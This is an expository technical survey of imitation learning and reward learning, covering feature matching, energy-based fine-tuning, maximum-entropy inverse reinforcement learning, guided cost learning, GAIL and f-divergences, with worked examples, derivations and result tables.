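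Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. In the example, 0.50 of the probability moves two units, so the distance is 1.00. If c were only 0.1 from a, the distance would be 0.05. The limit on how fast the reward can change also sets the reward at b halfway between the rewards at a and c, so a learner gets credit for partial progress. In simulated robot tasks, Xiao and colleagues' version beat their baselines with as little as one demonstration.

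This approach still requires a choice of distance. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the usual way of limiting the reward, a penalty on its gradient, ties the method to straight-line distance. Two positions on either side of a wall are close by this measure, even if walking from one to the other takes a long time. The paper replaces straight-line distance with a learned one.

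Maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the average features of two sets of examples. The features can come from a fixed list or from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The first round of Abbeel and Ng's method uses a fixed list. The weights that give the widest gap have a simple formula because they point from the learner's average features to the expert's.

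### Energy-based fine-tuning

Since a formula gives the best weights, nobody has to train a separate reward model. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, apply this to language models in a method called energy-based fine-tuning. Their features are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, read a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. For each prompt, the learner writes several short continuations. If y is the demonstration, a continuation ŷ receives the reward

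r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ)·(the average φ of the learner's other continuations).

The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to whatever else the learner tends to write. With one feature per answer, the rewards in the running example average 1.0 for a, 0 for b and −1.0 for c. They shrink to zero as the learner approaches the expert's probabilities, so small updates can avoid the overshoot to "always a". A prompt usually comes with only one demonstration, whose features are a noisy estimate of the expert's average. This noise adds a constant to the expected loss but doesn't change the expected gradient.

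Some features vary much more than others and would dominate the comparison, so Jelassi and colleagues rescale them using the learner's own samples. In theory, this replaces the limit on the weights with a penalty on the average squared score of learner samples. In the running example, the scores become 2.5, 0 and −0.91. Each is the expert's probability of giving that answer divided by the learner's, minus 1. If the learner never gives answer a, a high score for a is not penalised and the gap is unbounded again. With fewer samples than features, some directions in feature space are always unpenalised, and the practical version leaves them out.

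The main test involved training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 programming questions with reference answers. The table shows the best results for each method when it started from the base model. Cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises, is measured here on held-out data. Lower is better for both losses.

| Training | First-choice answer correct | One of 16 correct | Cross-entropy | Feature loss |
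|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning on unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Oddly, energy-based fine-tuning beat supervised fine-tuning on cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. It reached about 0.25 even without the small cross-entropy term that the method can include. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling, which makes feature matching approximate cross-entropy when the learner is already close to the expert. Reinforcement learning after a round of supervised fine-tuning did better on two other measures. It got 52.9% of single randomly sampled answers right, compared with at most 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning, and at least one of four right on 66.2% of problems, compared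 with at most 65.9%. On raw code, where no unit tests were available, energy-based fine-tuning got 54.8% of first-choice answers right and supervised fine-tuning got 50.4%.

Replacing the feature network's weights with random ones hurt results only modestly, and using a larger feature network barely helped. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing whole continuations, and the meaning of the features may matter less than expected. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and trained on continuations of only eight tokens, although the improvement in feature loss persisted on longer ones. Each update is slower than in supervised fine-tuning because the learner has to generate text.

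### When to use the gap

The linear gap is a good choice when people can list the features that matter, or can supply a distance that puts similar behaviours close together. It is also convenient when a formula gives the best reward. It is riskier with a large, freely trained reward model, because the result depends heavily on the limit placed on the scores, and examples that are already far apart still push the scores as hard as examples in the wrong order. Replacing the linear loss with a log-sigmoid weakens that push as the separation grows.

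*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a large family of imitation methods as matching averages of this kind, which statisticians call moments. These methods can't detect differences that leave the chosen averages unchanged. If the expert always writes 100 words and the learner writes 50 or 150 equally often, both average 100, and a reward proportional to length has a gap of zero. Adding squared length exposes the difference, since its average is 10,000 for the expert and 12,500 for the learner. Wiliński and colleagues, who fit a classifier to eight features of each response, let their reward use the squares and pairwise products of those features. Adding such terms doesn't help with a property that the original features don't record.

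Exact matching can also go wrong when demonstrations are few, because their averages contain noise. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) proves this with a two-state task. The expert always takes the same action, which leads to either state with equal probability, while an alternative action in the second state keeps the learner there. If, by chance, the demonstrations contain too many visits to the second state, the learner can match them better by sometimes taking the alternative action, which the expert never takes.

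## Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

The reward gap has no maximum unless an engineer limits the scores, and the choice of limit changes the result. Maximum likelihood replaces that limit with a probability model of the expert. Given a reward, the model assigns a probability to each way the expert could behave, and training looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable.

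### The maximum-entropy model

The standard model comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It makes behaviour exponentially more probable the higher its reward:

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z,

where r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over every possible trajectory, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72, so the expert may make mistakes but rarely makes expensive ones.

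The driver from the first section chooses the 15-minute ring road on 80% of mornings and each of the two 25-minute trips through the centre on 10%. If the reward is −c for each minute, the model makes the ring road exp(10c) times as likely as either of the other trips. The driver chooses it 8 times as often, so the best fit is c = (log 8)/10, or about 0.21, and the model then reproduces the driver's percentages exactly. With c equal to 1, the model would make the ring road about 22,000 times as likely. The size of the fitted reward therefore measures how consistently the driver chooses the faster trip.

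A driver who always turned left at the square would also average 17 minutes, so the average alone doesn't determine how often to turn right. Of all the distributions with the right average, the exponential model is the one with the highest entropy, which gives the model its name and divides the centre trips equally between left and right. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, state that whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it by maximum likelihood and maximising entropy under matched feature averages are two forms of the same problem. Abbeel and Ng also matched feature averages, but many mixtures of policies can do that, whereas maximising entropy gives a single answer.

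When actions have random outcomes, the model must also include the probabilities of those outcomes. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) multiplies exp(r(τ)) by the probability of the starting state and of each state transition. However, a high reward then raises the probability of favourable random outcomes as well as good choices, even though a policy cannot control those outcomes. Brian Ziebart's later work on maximum causal entropy corrects this. Language models avoid the problem because their state transitions are deterministic.

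### The contrastive gradient

Deriving the gradient for a single prompt with possible answers y takes five lines. Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the reward model's adjustable weights.

1. Take the logarithm of the model: log p(y) = r(y) − log Z.
2. Average over the demonstrations: L = (average r over demonstrations) − log Z.
3. Differentiate the last term: ∇log Z = ∇Z / Z = Σ exp(r(y)) ∇r(y) / Z.
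4. Since exp(r(y))/Z is p(y), that sum is the average of ∇r over answers drawn from p.
5. So ∇L = (average ∇r over demonstrations) − (average ∇r over samples from p).

The distribution p is the policy that the reward induces, or how the expert would behave if the model and the current reward were right. Each update raises the scores of what the expert did and lowers those of what the current reward predicts.

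Dropping the second term leaves the gradient of the one-sided objective J and brings back all of J's problems, because J lacks the log Z term. Adding k to every score raises both the average over demonstrations and log Z by k, so L stays the same. L is also bounded above because no probability can exceed 1. In the running example, its maximum is −0.75, which it reaches when p equals the expert's distribution. At that point the two averages in line 5 cancel and training stops.

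The gradient of the plain reward gap has the same form, but its samples come from a fixed learner, so the coefficients never change and the scores keep growing. With maximum likelihood, c appears less often in p as soon as its score falls, so the gradient pushes that score down less strongly.

L has an upper bound, but the scores that maximise it may not be finite. If a small set of demonstrations happens not to include c, L keeps increasing as r(c) falls towards minus infinity. The model also assumes that the expert chose from every possible answer. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a person may never have considered most of the answers that Z includes.

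### Guided cost learning

Dynamic programming can compute Z exactly in small problems, but larger ones have too many possible behaviours for that. The language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹¹ different answers of 100 tokens. A robot arm with continuous movements has infinitely many possible trajectories.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from the learner's own behaviour. They describe the method in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Suppose q(τ) is the probability that the learner produces trajectory τ. Each learner sample gets the weight

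w = exp(r(τ)) / q(τ),

and the average weight is an estimate of Z. In the gradient, a weighted average over learner samples replaces the average over samples from p. This technique is called importance sampling.

In the running example, a flat reward of zero gives a, b and c weights of 5, 4 and 1.82. A hundred learner samples contain 20 copies of a, 25 of b and 55 of c, so each answer has a total weight of 100. The weighted samples therefore behave like draws from the uniform policy that a flat reward induces. Without the weights, the gradient would be that of the plain reward gap between the expert and this learner. Some earlier methods dropped the weights. Finn and colleagues show that doing so makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent, meaning that more samples don't bring it to the right value, and fails to recover good costs.

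Importance sampling is unreliable when the learner rarely produces high-reward behaviour, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. The ideal sampling distribution q is proportional to exp(r), but this is the distribution the method is trying to estimate, so Finn and colleagues approach it gradually.

1. Start with a random controller, or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
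3. Update the cost using the demonstrations and the accumulated samples.
4. Improve the controller on the new cost, with a limit on how far it can move in one round.
5. Return to step 2.

This method changes the cost inside the policy's training loop, so the same robot trials are used to train both the cost and the policy. Earlier methods usually trained a policy to completion every time they changed the reward. The limit in step 4 also stops the controller from overfitting to a poor early cost. Because the stored samples come from many controllers, the weights use the average of those controllers' probabilities in place of q.

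The one-sided failure can easily return when batches are small. Finn and colleagues found that the objective could then become unbounded, and often did, unless they added the demonstrations to the learner samples. In the running example, a batch of five learner samples contains no a about a third of the time. Raising r(a) in such a batch increases the average over demonstrations without changing the estimate of Z, so nothing limits the score. Adding the demonstrations to the sample puts a into the estimate. The weights then require the probability that the expert would produce each demonstration. This probability is unknown, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian distribution.

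The method let Finn and colleagues use neural networks as cost functions without hand-designing features. A physical PR2 robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack, and the method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks. They found that adapting the sampling distribution was crucial on complex robots. The learned cost can't always be reused, so they recommend keeping the trained controller when a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to yield a good general cost.

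### Adding a reference policy

With the KL penalty that language-model training usually includes, the policy π for a given prompt x maximises

(average r(x, y) over answers from π) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here, π_ref is the reference policy, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from π. *Escaping the Verifier* derives the best policy.

1. Write the objective as the average, over answers from π, of r + β log π_ref − β log π.
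2. Define a candidate policy, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers.
3. Take its logarithm and rearrange: r + β log π_ref = β log π* + β log Z(x).
4. Substitute this into line 1. The objective becomes −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and the highest achievable value is β log Z(x). If the reference policy is uniform and β is 1, this is the maximum-entropy model again.

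In the running example, the starting learner is the reference and β is 1. Rewards of log 3.5, 0 and −log 11 should then turn this learner into the expert.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | log 3.5 = 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.55 | −log 11 = −2.40 | 1/11 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 1, so Z(x) is 1 and the last column is the policy, which matches the expert's. Each reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the reference probability. Adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the policy, because Z(x) cancels that number.

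Gradient ascent finds this reward even when the expert's probabilities are not known in advance. The next table shows the ascent from a flat reward, using steps of size 1 and the exact averages in the gradient.

| Steps | r(a), r(b), r(c) | Induced policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.05, −0.03, −1.02 | 0.57, 0.24, 0.20 |
| Limit | 1.63, 0.38, −2.02 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |

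Subtracting 0.38 from the final scores gives 1.25, 0 and −2.40. The first step is the same as for the plain reward gap, but the later steps shrink, so training ends at the expert's 70% instead of continuing to "always a".

This works only if policy training uses the same β and reference policy as the reward fitting. With the same reward but β cut to 0.5, the learner gives answer a 91% of the time and answer c only 0.2%. The reference policy must also give some probability to every answer the expert gives, because no finite reward can raise an answer's probability from zero.

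### The two-level problem

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, asked whether a reward model learned only from demonstrations could improve a language model. Developers normally reserve reward models for preference data, in which people compare two answers, and use supervised fine-tuning for demonstrations. The paper is an early application of this likelihood approach to language models. It states the task as a problem with two levels:

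- The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward, including the KL penalty.
- The upper level chooses the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest average log-probability.

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the same average log-probability but adjusts the policy directly. If the reward model can give any score to any answer, the two approaches have the same solution. Any policy π that covers the same answers as the reference is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), so requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward rules out none of these policies. Any advantage of learning a reward must come from the limits of a real reward model, the way it scores answers outside the data, or the training procedure.

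Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three possible answers, a uniform reference policy and one demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning gives the demonstrated answer all the probability, whereas their method leaves some for the other two. This result depends on their assumption that the reward lies between 0 and some maximum R. With R = 1, the demonstrated answer gets 58% of the probability when β is 1 and 99.99% when β is 0.1, the value in their experiments.

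*Escaping the Verifier* gives a different reason for learning a reward. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the expert's answer is a sum over every reasoning trace that could lead to it. That sum is intractable, so ordinary maximum likelihood isn't practical. A reward model that scores only the question and answer avoids the sum, because the policy can choose its own reasoning. The final method solved 54.4% of problems on an arithmetic puzzle, against 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning. However, it replaces the simple reward update with a critic that compares pairs of answers, so the likelihood argument can't explain the whole gain.

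### From likelihood to the reward gap

Solving the lower level completely for each candidate reward would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 turns the two levels into a minimax problem, in which one of the reward and the policy is chosen to maximize a quantity and the other to minimize it. The proof reuses the closed form.

1. Insert π* into the log-likelihood. Apart from a constant, it equals (average r over demonstrations)/β − log Z(x), averaged over prompts.
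2. The highest value of the policy's objective is β log Z(x). Dividing by β, log Z(x) is the maximum over π of (average r over answers from π)/β − KL(π‖π_ref).
3. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of its negative.

The result is

max over r, min over π: (reward gap between the expert and π)/β + KL(π‖π_ref).

Fitting the reward therefore compares the demonstrations with the policy's answers, even though the original problem involved only the likelihood of the demonstrations. In the running example, the gap between the expert and the starting learner under the final reward is 1.83. The gap between the expert and the trained policy is zero, which leaves only the KL term, 0.76.

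The equivalence requires the policy to be the best response to the current reward. If the policy stays fixed while the reward trains, the KL term is constant and the reward step maximises the plain reward gap, which has no upper limit. Zeng and colleagues point out this problem and replace the linear loss with a log-sigmoid. *Escaping the Verifier* also uses the current policy in place of the optimal one, which is a reasonable approximation only if the policy stays close to optimal as the reward changes.

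### Li and colleagues' algorithms

The main algorithm, reward-learning fine-tuning, alternates between training a reward model and training a policy. In each of T rounds, it samples answers from the current policy and makes K updates that raise the reward of demonstrations and lower the reward of those samples. It then trains the policy on the new reward by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues set T to 1 in their experiments, so they trained the reward once, on the whole data set, and kept it frozen while training the policy.

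A variant of the method needs fewer resources because it has no separate reward model. Rearranging the closed form gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Training can then adjust the policy directly, raising the log-probability of the demonstration and lowering that of a sampled answer. With only one round of sampling, this is the same as self-play fine-tuning, a method published a few months earlier. The variant needs no more memory than supervised fine-tuning, but generating the samples takes extra time.

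Li and colleagues credit the contrast with sampled answers for the method's success, but in the variant that needs less compute, this can't be the full explanation. A policy's probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero over its own fresh samples. With fresh samples and a linear loss, the sampled-answer term therefore averages to zero, leaving the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The practical version differs because it reuses older samples and passes the difference through a log-sigmoid.

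### Learning to rank from preferred answers

The most interesting experiment used Anthropic-HH, a data set in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two answers. Li and colleagues trained models only on the preferred answers, then measured which answer in held-out pairs each model gave a higher probability. The rejected answers were more probable under supervised fine-tuning, but the preferred answers were more probable under both new methods.

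This is encouraging, but the training data contained more preference information than the set-up suggests. Li and colleagues selected the 10,000 training answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, which other researchers had built to predict human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the same model to score the trained policies, and reward-learning fine-tuning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 answers. That comparison is fair to both methods, but it doesn't show how well either would do with unfiltered demonstrations. The ranking measure is also sensitive to length, since every additional token lowers an answer's probability. The policy had only 1.4 billion parameters and the learned reward model only 1 billion.

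A second ranking test used a larger model and a preference data set it had not trained on. The score here was log(π/π_ref), which removes some of the effect of length. The less compute-intensive variant ranked 55.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 42.8% for self-play fine-tuning and 42.6% for supervised fine-tuning. Guessing would get 50%, so the demonstrations taught the model only a little about rejected answers.

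### The leaderboard result

The paper's main result is a rise from 59.47% to 61.03% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average over six tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. This result comes from the variant that needs less compute, so it isn't evidence about a separate reward model. Training started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and used 50,000 conversations. The detailed results give the starting score as 59.48% and show how much difference sampling new answers more often made.

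| Passes over the data | Rounds of sampling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (self-play fine-tuning) | 60.32% |
| 2 | 5 | 60.71% |
| 2 | 8 | 59.85% |
| 4 | 2 (self-play fine-tuning) | 61.02% |
| 4 | 10 | 61.03% |
| 4 | 16 | 60.25% |

After four passes, the best average score is 0.01 points above that of self-play fine-tuning, and more rounds don't steadily improve it. Li and colleagues give no error bars for these averages. The mathematics score rose from 31.92% to 34.34%, but the broad knowledge score fell from 58.86% to 57.72%.

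These results don't include a model that received more supervised fine-tuning instead. A smaller experiment includes this comparison, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Supervised fine-tuning reached 59.86%, self-play fine-tuning 60.13% and the new variant 60.87%. This is better evidence that the method improves on supervised fine-tuning, though the gain is modest, at about one point on one model.

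Zeng and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, later tested a separate reward model that was refitted repeatedly. They started from another 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded out of ten. One round of reward and policy training raised the score to 6.33, and a second raised it to 6.60. Self-play fine-tuning reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. The comparison supports keeping a separate reward model, but it doesn't test the exact likelihood gradient because the reward update used the log-sigmoid loss.

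### The convergence claim

Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the smallest expected squared gradient reached during training is at most of the order of

1/√(TK) + 1/T.

The proof assumes that the policy's probabilities stay above a fixed positive level, and that their gradients are bounded and change smoothly. For the version with a separate reward model, it also assumes that each round finds the exact best policy for the current reward.

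As T and K both grow, the bound goes to zero, so training gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer improve the likelihood. With a neural network, this point need not give the best reward, and the induced policy need not match the expert's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what the policy converges to. With a single round, the 1/T term equals 1 however large K is, so the theorem gives no assurance about the frozen reward they tested.

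The constants are another weakness, because they grow with the inverse fourth power of the lowest probability the policy may assign. Long answers have tiny probabilities; one of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The bound therefore gives little idea of how long a real language model would need to train.

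## Fitting the reward as a classifier

Maximum likelihood needs an estimate of Z, which is a sum over every possible behaviour. Training a classifier avoids that sum, because the classifier only has to predict which data set an example came from. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) works this way. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a neural network, the discriminator, on state-action pairs from the expert and the learner. Its output, D(s, u), lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training looks for the D that maximises

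V = (average of log D over demonstrations) + (average of log(1 − D) over learner samples).

This objective is the usual two-class cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. A demonstration with a score of 0.9 adds −0.11 and one with a score of 0.1 adds −2.30, so confident mistakes lower the objective the most. Scoring everything near 1, which was optimal for the one-sided objective, makes the second average very negative. The best constant score is 0.5, which gives V = −1.39, and any real difference between the data sets allows a higher value.

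The discriminator and the policy train in turns:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator to increase V.
3. Take a reinforcement-learning step on the policy, with −log(1 − D) as the reward for each pair.
4. Return to step 1.

For step 3, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one noisy update can move the policy.

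Papers differ in which class they label 1. Ho and Ermon label the learner 1, so their policy minimises log D as a cost. Santana notes that most modern implementations label the expert 1, and the formulas here do the same. Some papers mix the two conventions. For example, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) has a loss with the learner as 1 and a reward that makes sense only with the expert as 1. Copying the loss from one source and the reward from another can train the learner to look less like the expert.

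### The best discriminator

Hold the learner fixed and let D take any value for each behaviour. If the expert produces a behaviour with probability p and the learner with probability q, that behaviour adds p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero when

D = p/(p + q).

| Answer | Expert, p | Learner, q | Best D | Density ratio, p/q | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
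| a | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 1/11 | −2.40 |

The odds, D/(1 − D), equal p/q, so the log-odds are the logarithm of the density ratio. Most networks compute the log-odds before converting them to a probability, so getting them takes no extra computation. The three log-odds here are the same rewards that turned this learner into the expert in the maximum-likelihood section, where the learner was the reference policy and the KL penalty had a weight of 1. Fitting the classifier gives these rewards without estimating Z.

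This result gives the two data sets equal weight. Santana's version pools all the pairs into one labelled set, so the larger data set counts for more. With ten times as many learner samples as demonstrations, the best D for b drops to 0.09, and all the log-odds fall by 2.30. This constant shift is harmless when every episode has the same length, but not when the learner can end an episode early.

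### The derivation from inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon arrived at the classifier by asking which policy results from inferring a reward from the expert and then fully training a policy on it. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning includes an entropy bonus H(π) for the policy and a penalty ψ(r) on the reward. In terms of rewards, the argument has three steps.

1. Write each average reward as a sum over occupancy measures, ρ_E for the expert and ρ_π for the learner. The reward maximises, and the policy minimises, Σ(ρ_E − ρ_π)r − ψ(r) − H(π).
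2. The order of the maximum and minimum makes no difference to the solution, so find the best reward for each policy first.
3. The highest value of Σ(ρ_E − ρ_π)r − ψ(r) then depends only on how the two occupancy measures differ. The final policy minimises this difference minus its own entropy.

The penalty ψ therefore determines how the difference is measured. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, which would forbid every state-action pair missing from a small set of demonstrations. A penalty of zero inside a fixed class of rewards and infinity outside it gives the apprenticeship methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. GAIL allows any positive reward and sets ψ to the average of r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ) over the demonstrations.

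Now substitute r = −log(1 − D), which makes 1 − e⁻ʳ equal to D. The reward gap minus the penalty is

(average r over demonstrations − average r over learner samples) − average of (r − log D) over demonstrations.

The two averages of r over demonstrations cancel, leaving V, so GAIL's loss is the plain reward gap with a particular penalty. Raising a demonstration's score can no longer increase the objective indefinitely, because only log D remains and it can't exceed zero.

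Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The table gives average scores on four of them, with the number of demonstrations in brackets. Feature matching uses Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards, and the game method uses Syed and Schapire's.

| Task | Random policy | Cloning | Feature matching | Game method | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
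| Ant (4) | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (4) | −43 | −11 | – | – | −67 | −4 |

The first three tasks involve walking or running, and GAIL was far ahead on all of them. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, GAIL did worse than a random policy when given four demonstrations, but came close to cloning when given more. It also needed 25 million steps of practice on HalfCheetah, while cloning needed none. The set-up also somewhat favours GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied it, explain that it keeps only one step in twenty from each demonstration to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL on full recordings.

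### Jensen–Shannon and other divergences

Putting D = p/(p + q) back into V shows what the policy minimises. If m is the average of p and q, then log D is log(p/m) − log 2, and log(1 − D) is log(q/m) − log 2. Averaging gives

V = KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) − 2 log 2.

Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two KL terms the Jensen–Shannon divergence, although most authors halve it. In the running example, the sum is 0.39. It reaches zero only when the learner matches the expert, and D is then 0.5 everywhere. The argument assumes the discriminator reaches its optimum before each policy update, but the algorithm takes only one gradient step on the discriminator.

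The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each has the form

D_f = Σ q f(p/q),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. To estimate one from samples, define f*(t) as the maximum over x of tx − f(x). Then f(x) is at least tx − f*(t) for every t. Choosing a value T of t for each behaviour and adding up gives

D_f ≥ (average of T over demonstrations) − (average of f*(T) over learner samples).

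The two sides are equal when T = f′(p/q), so training T to maximise the right-hand side estimates the divergence, as training D did. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound to compare imitation methods.

| Divergence | f(x) | Best T | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | x log x | 1 + log(p/q) | 0.76 |
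| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | −log x | −q/p | 1.07 |
| Jensen–Shannon | x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2) | log(2D) | 0.39 |
| Total variation | Half the distance from x to 1 | ½ if p > q, −½ if p < q | 0.50 |

All four are zero when the learner matches the expert, so the choice among them matters most when the learner can't. In one test by Ke and colleagues, the expert takes two of three actions equally often and never takes the third, like a driver who passes an obstacle on the left or the right but never hits it. The learner can always take the first action, always take the second, or use a mixture that takes each with probability ε and the third the rest of the time. Forward KL is infinite for a learner that never takes an action the expert takes, so minimising it gives the mixture. Reverse KL is infinite for a learner that takes an action the expert never takes, so minimising it gives a single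 safe action. The result for Jensen–Shannon depends on ε. With ε at 0.3, it is lower for the mixture (0.33 against 0.43), which hits the obstacle 40% of the time. With ε at 0.1, it is lower for a single action (0.43 against 0.85).

Reverse KL is attractive for steering round obstacles, but it may discard variety that an engineer wants to keep. It is also hard to estimate because its best T is unbounded. In their larger robot simulations, Ke and colleagues had to mix 20% of the true reward into the signal for both reverse KL and GAIL, so those results don't show how well either works from demonstrations alone. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) also found that minimising f-divergences through reinforcement learning is prone to numerical instability.

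Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) conclude in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that these methods beat cloning mainly because they match the expert's states as well as its actions. Their experiments compared cloning with two adversarial methods on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, the method that minimises reverse KL scored 8,043, and the one that minimises forward KL scored 7,924. The direction of the KL divergence doesn't seem to explain the gain, since cloning also minimises a forward KL, but only over actions in states the expert visited.

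The paper's forward-KL reward is −(p/q) log(p/q), which gives −4.38 for a, 0 for b and 0.22 for c in the running example, so a policy update that holds these rewards fixed moves probability away from a, the answer the learner should give more often. The method worked in the paper's simulations, but a reward that increases with p/q is easier to trust.

### Turning the score into a reward

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats estimating the density ratio and assigning a reward to it as separate steps, so the same discriminator can supply several rewards.

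| Reward | Range | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | Rewards for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | Negative | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | −0.25, −0.69, −2.48 |
| −log(1 − D) | Positive | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 1.50, 0.69, 0.09 |
| Log-odds | Any number | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | 1.25, 0, −2.40 |

The log-odds are the sum of the other two rewards, log D and −log(1 − D). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later relative of GAIL, uses the log-odds as its reward, which corresponds to the reverse KL divergence. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

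The rewards log D, −log(1 − D) and the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), all rank behaviours in the same order, but they are most sensitive to changes in D over different ranges. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so D is near 0 for almost everything the learner does. If D rises from 0.001 to 0.01, −log(1 − D) rises by only 0.009, whereas log D rises by 2.30. Near D = 1, −log(1 − D) is the more sensitive of the two. The log-odds are sensitive at both ends, so a discriminator that separates the data almost perfectly can produce very large rewards of either sign.

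### Survival bias

The sign of the reward matters when the learner can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose the learner matches the expert, so that D is 0.5 everywhere. Each step then gives a reward of 0.69 under −log(1 − D) and −0.69 under log D. Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner gets a total of 6.6 under −log(1 − D) for finishing a task in 10 steps, but 69 for stalling forever. Under log D, a robot that keeps hopping for 1,000 steps gets −69, while one that falls over immediately, with a D of 0.01 on its only step, gets −4.6.

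Kostrikov and colleagues show that stalling can increase the learner's return even when the discriminator recognises it. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator assigns D = 1/2 to the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 to the move to the goal and 0 to the move back. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the loop 2.44. The backward move has zero reward, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first move again.

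The divergence argument doesn't rule this out. Ghasemipour and colleagues' proof for undiscounted tasks assumes that every episode has the same length, so the total reward is a fixed number of steps times the average reward. If the length can vary, the learner can raise its total without getting closer to the expert. Using the log-odds removes the bias at D = 0.5, but early in training most of the learner's steps have negative log-odds, which again encourages it to finish early.

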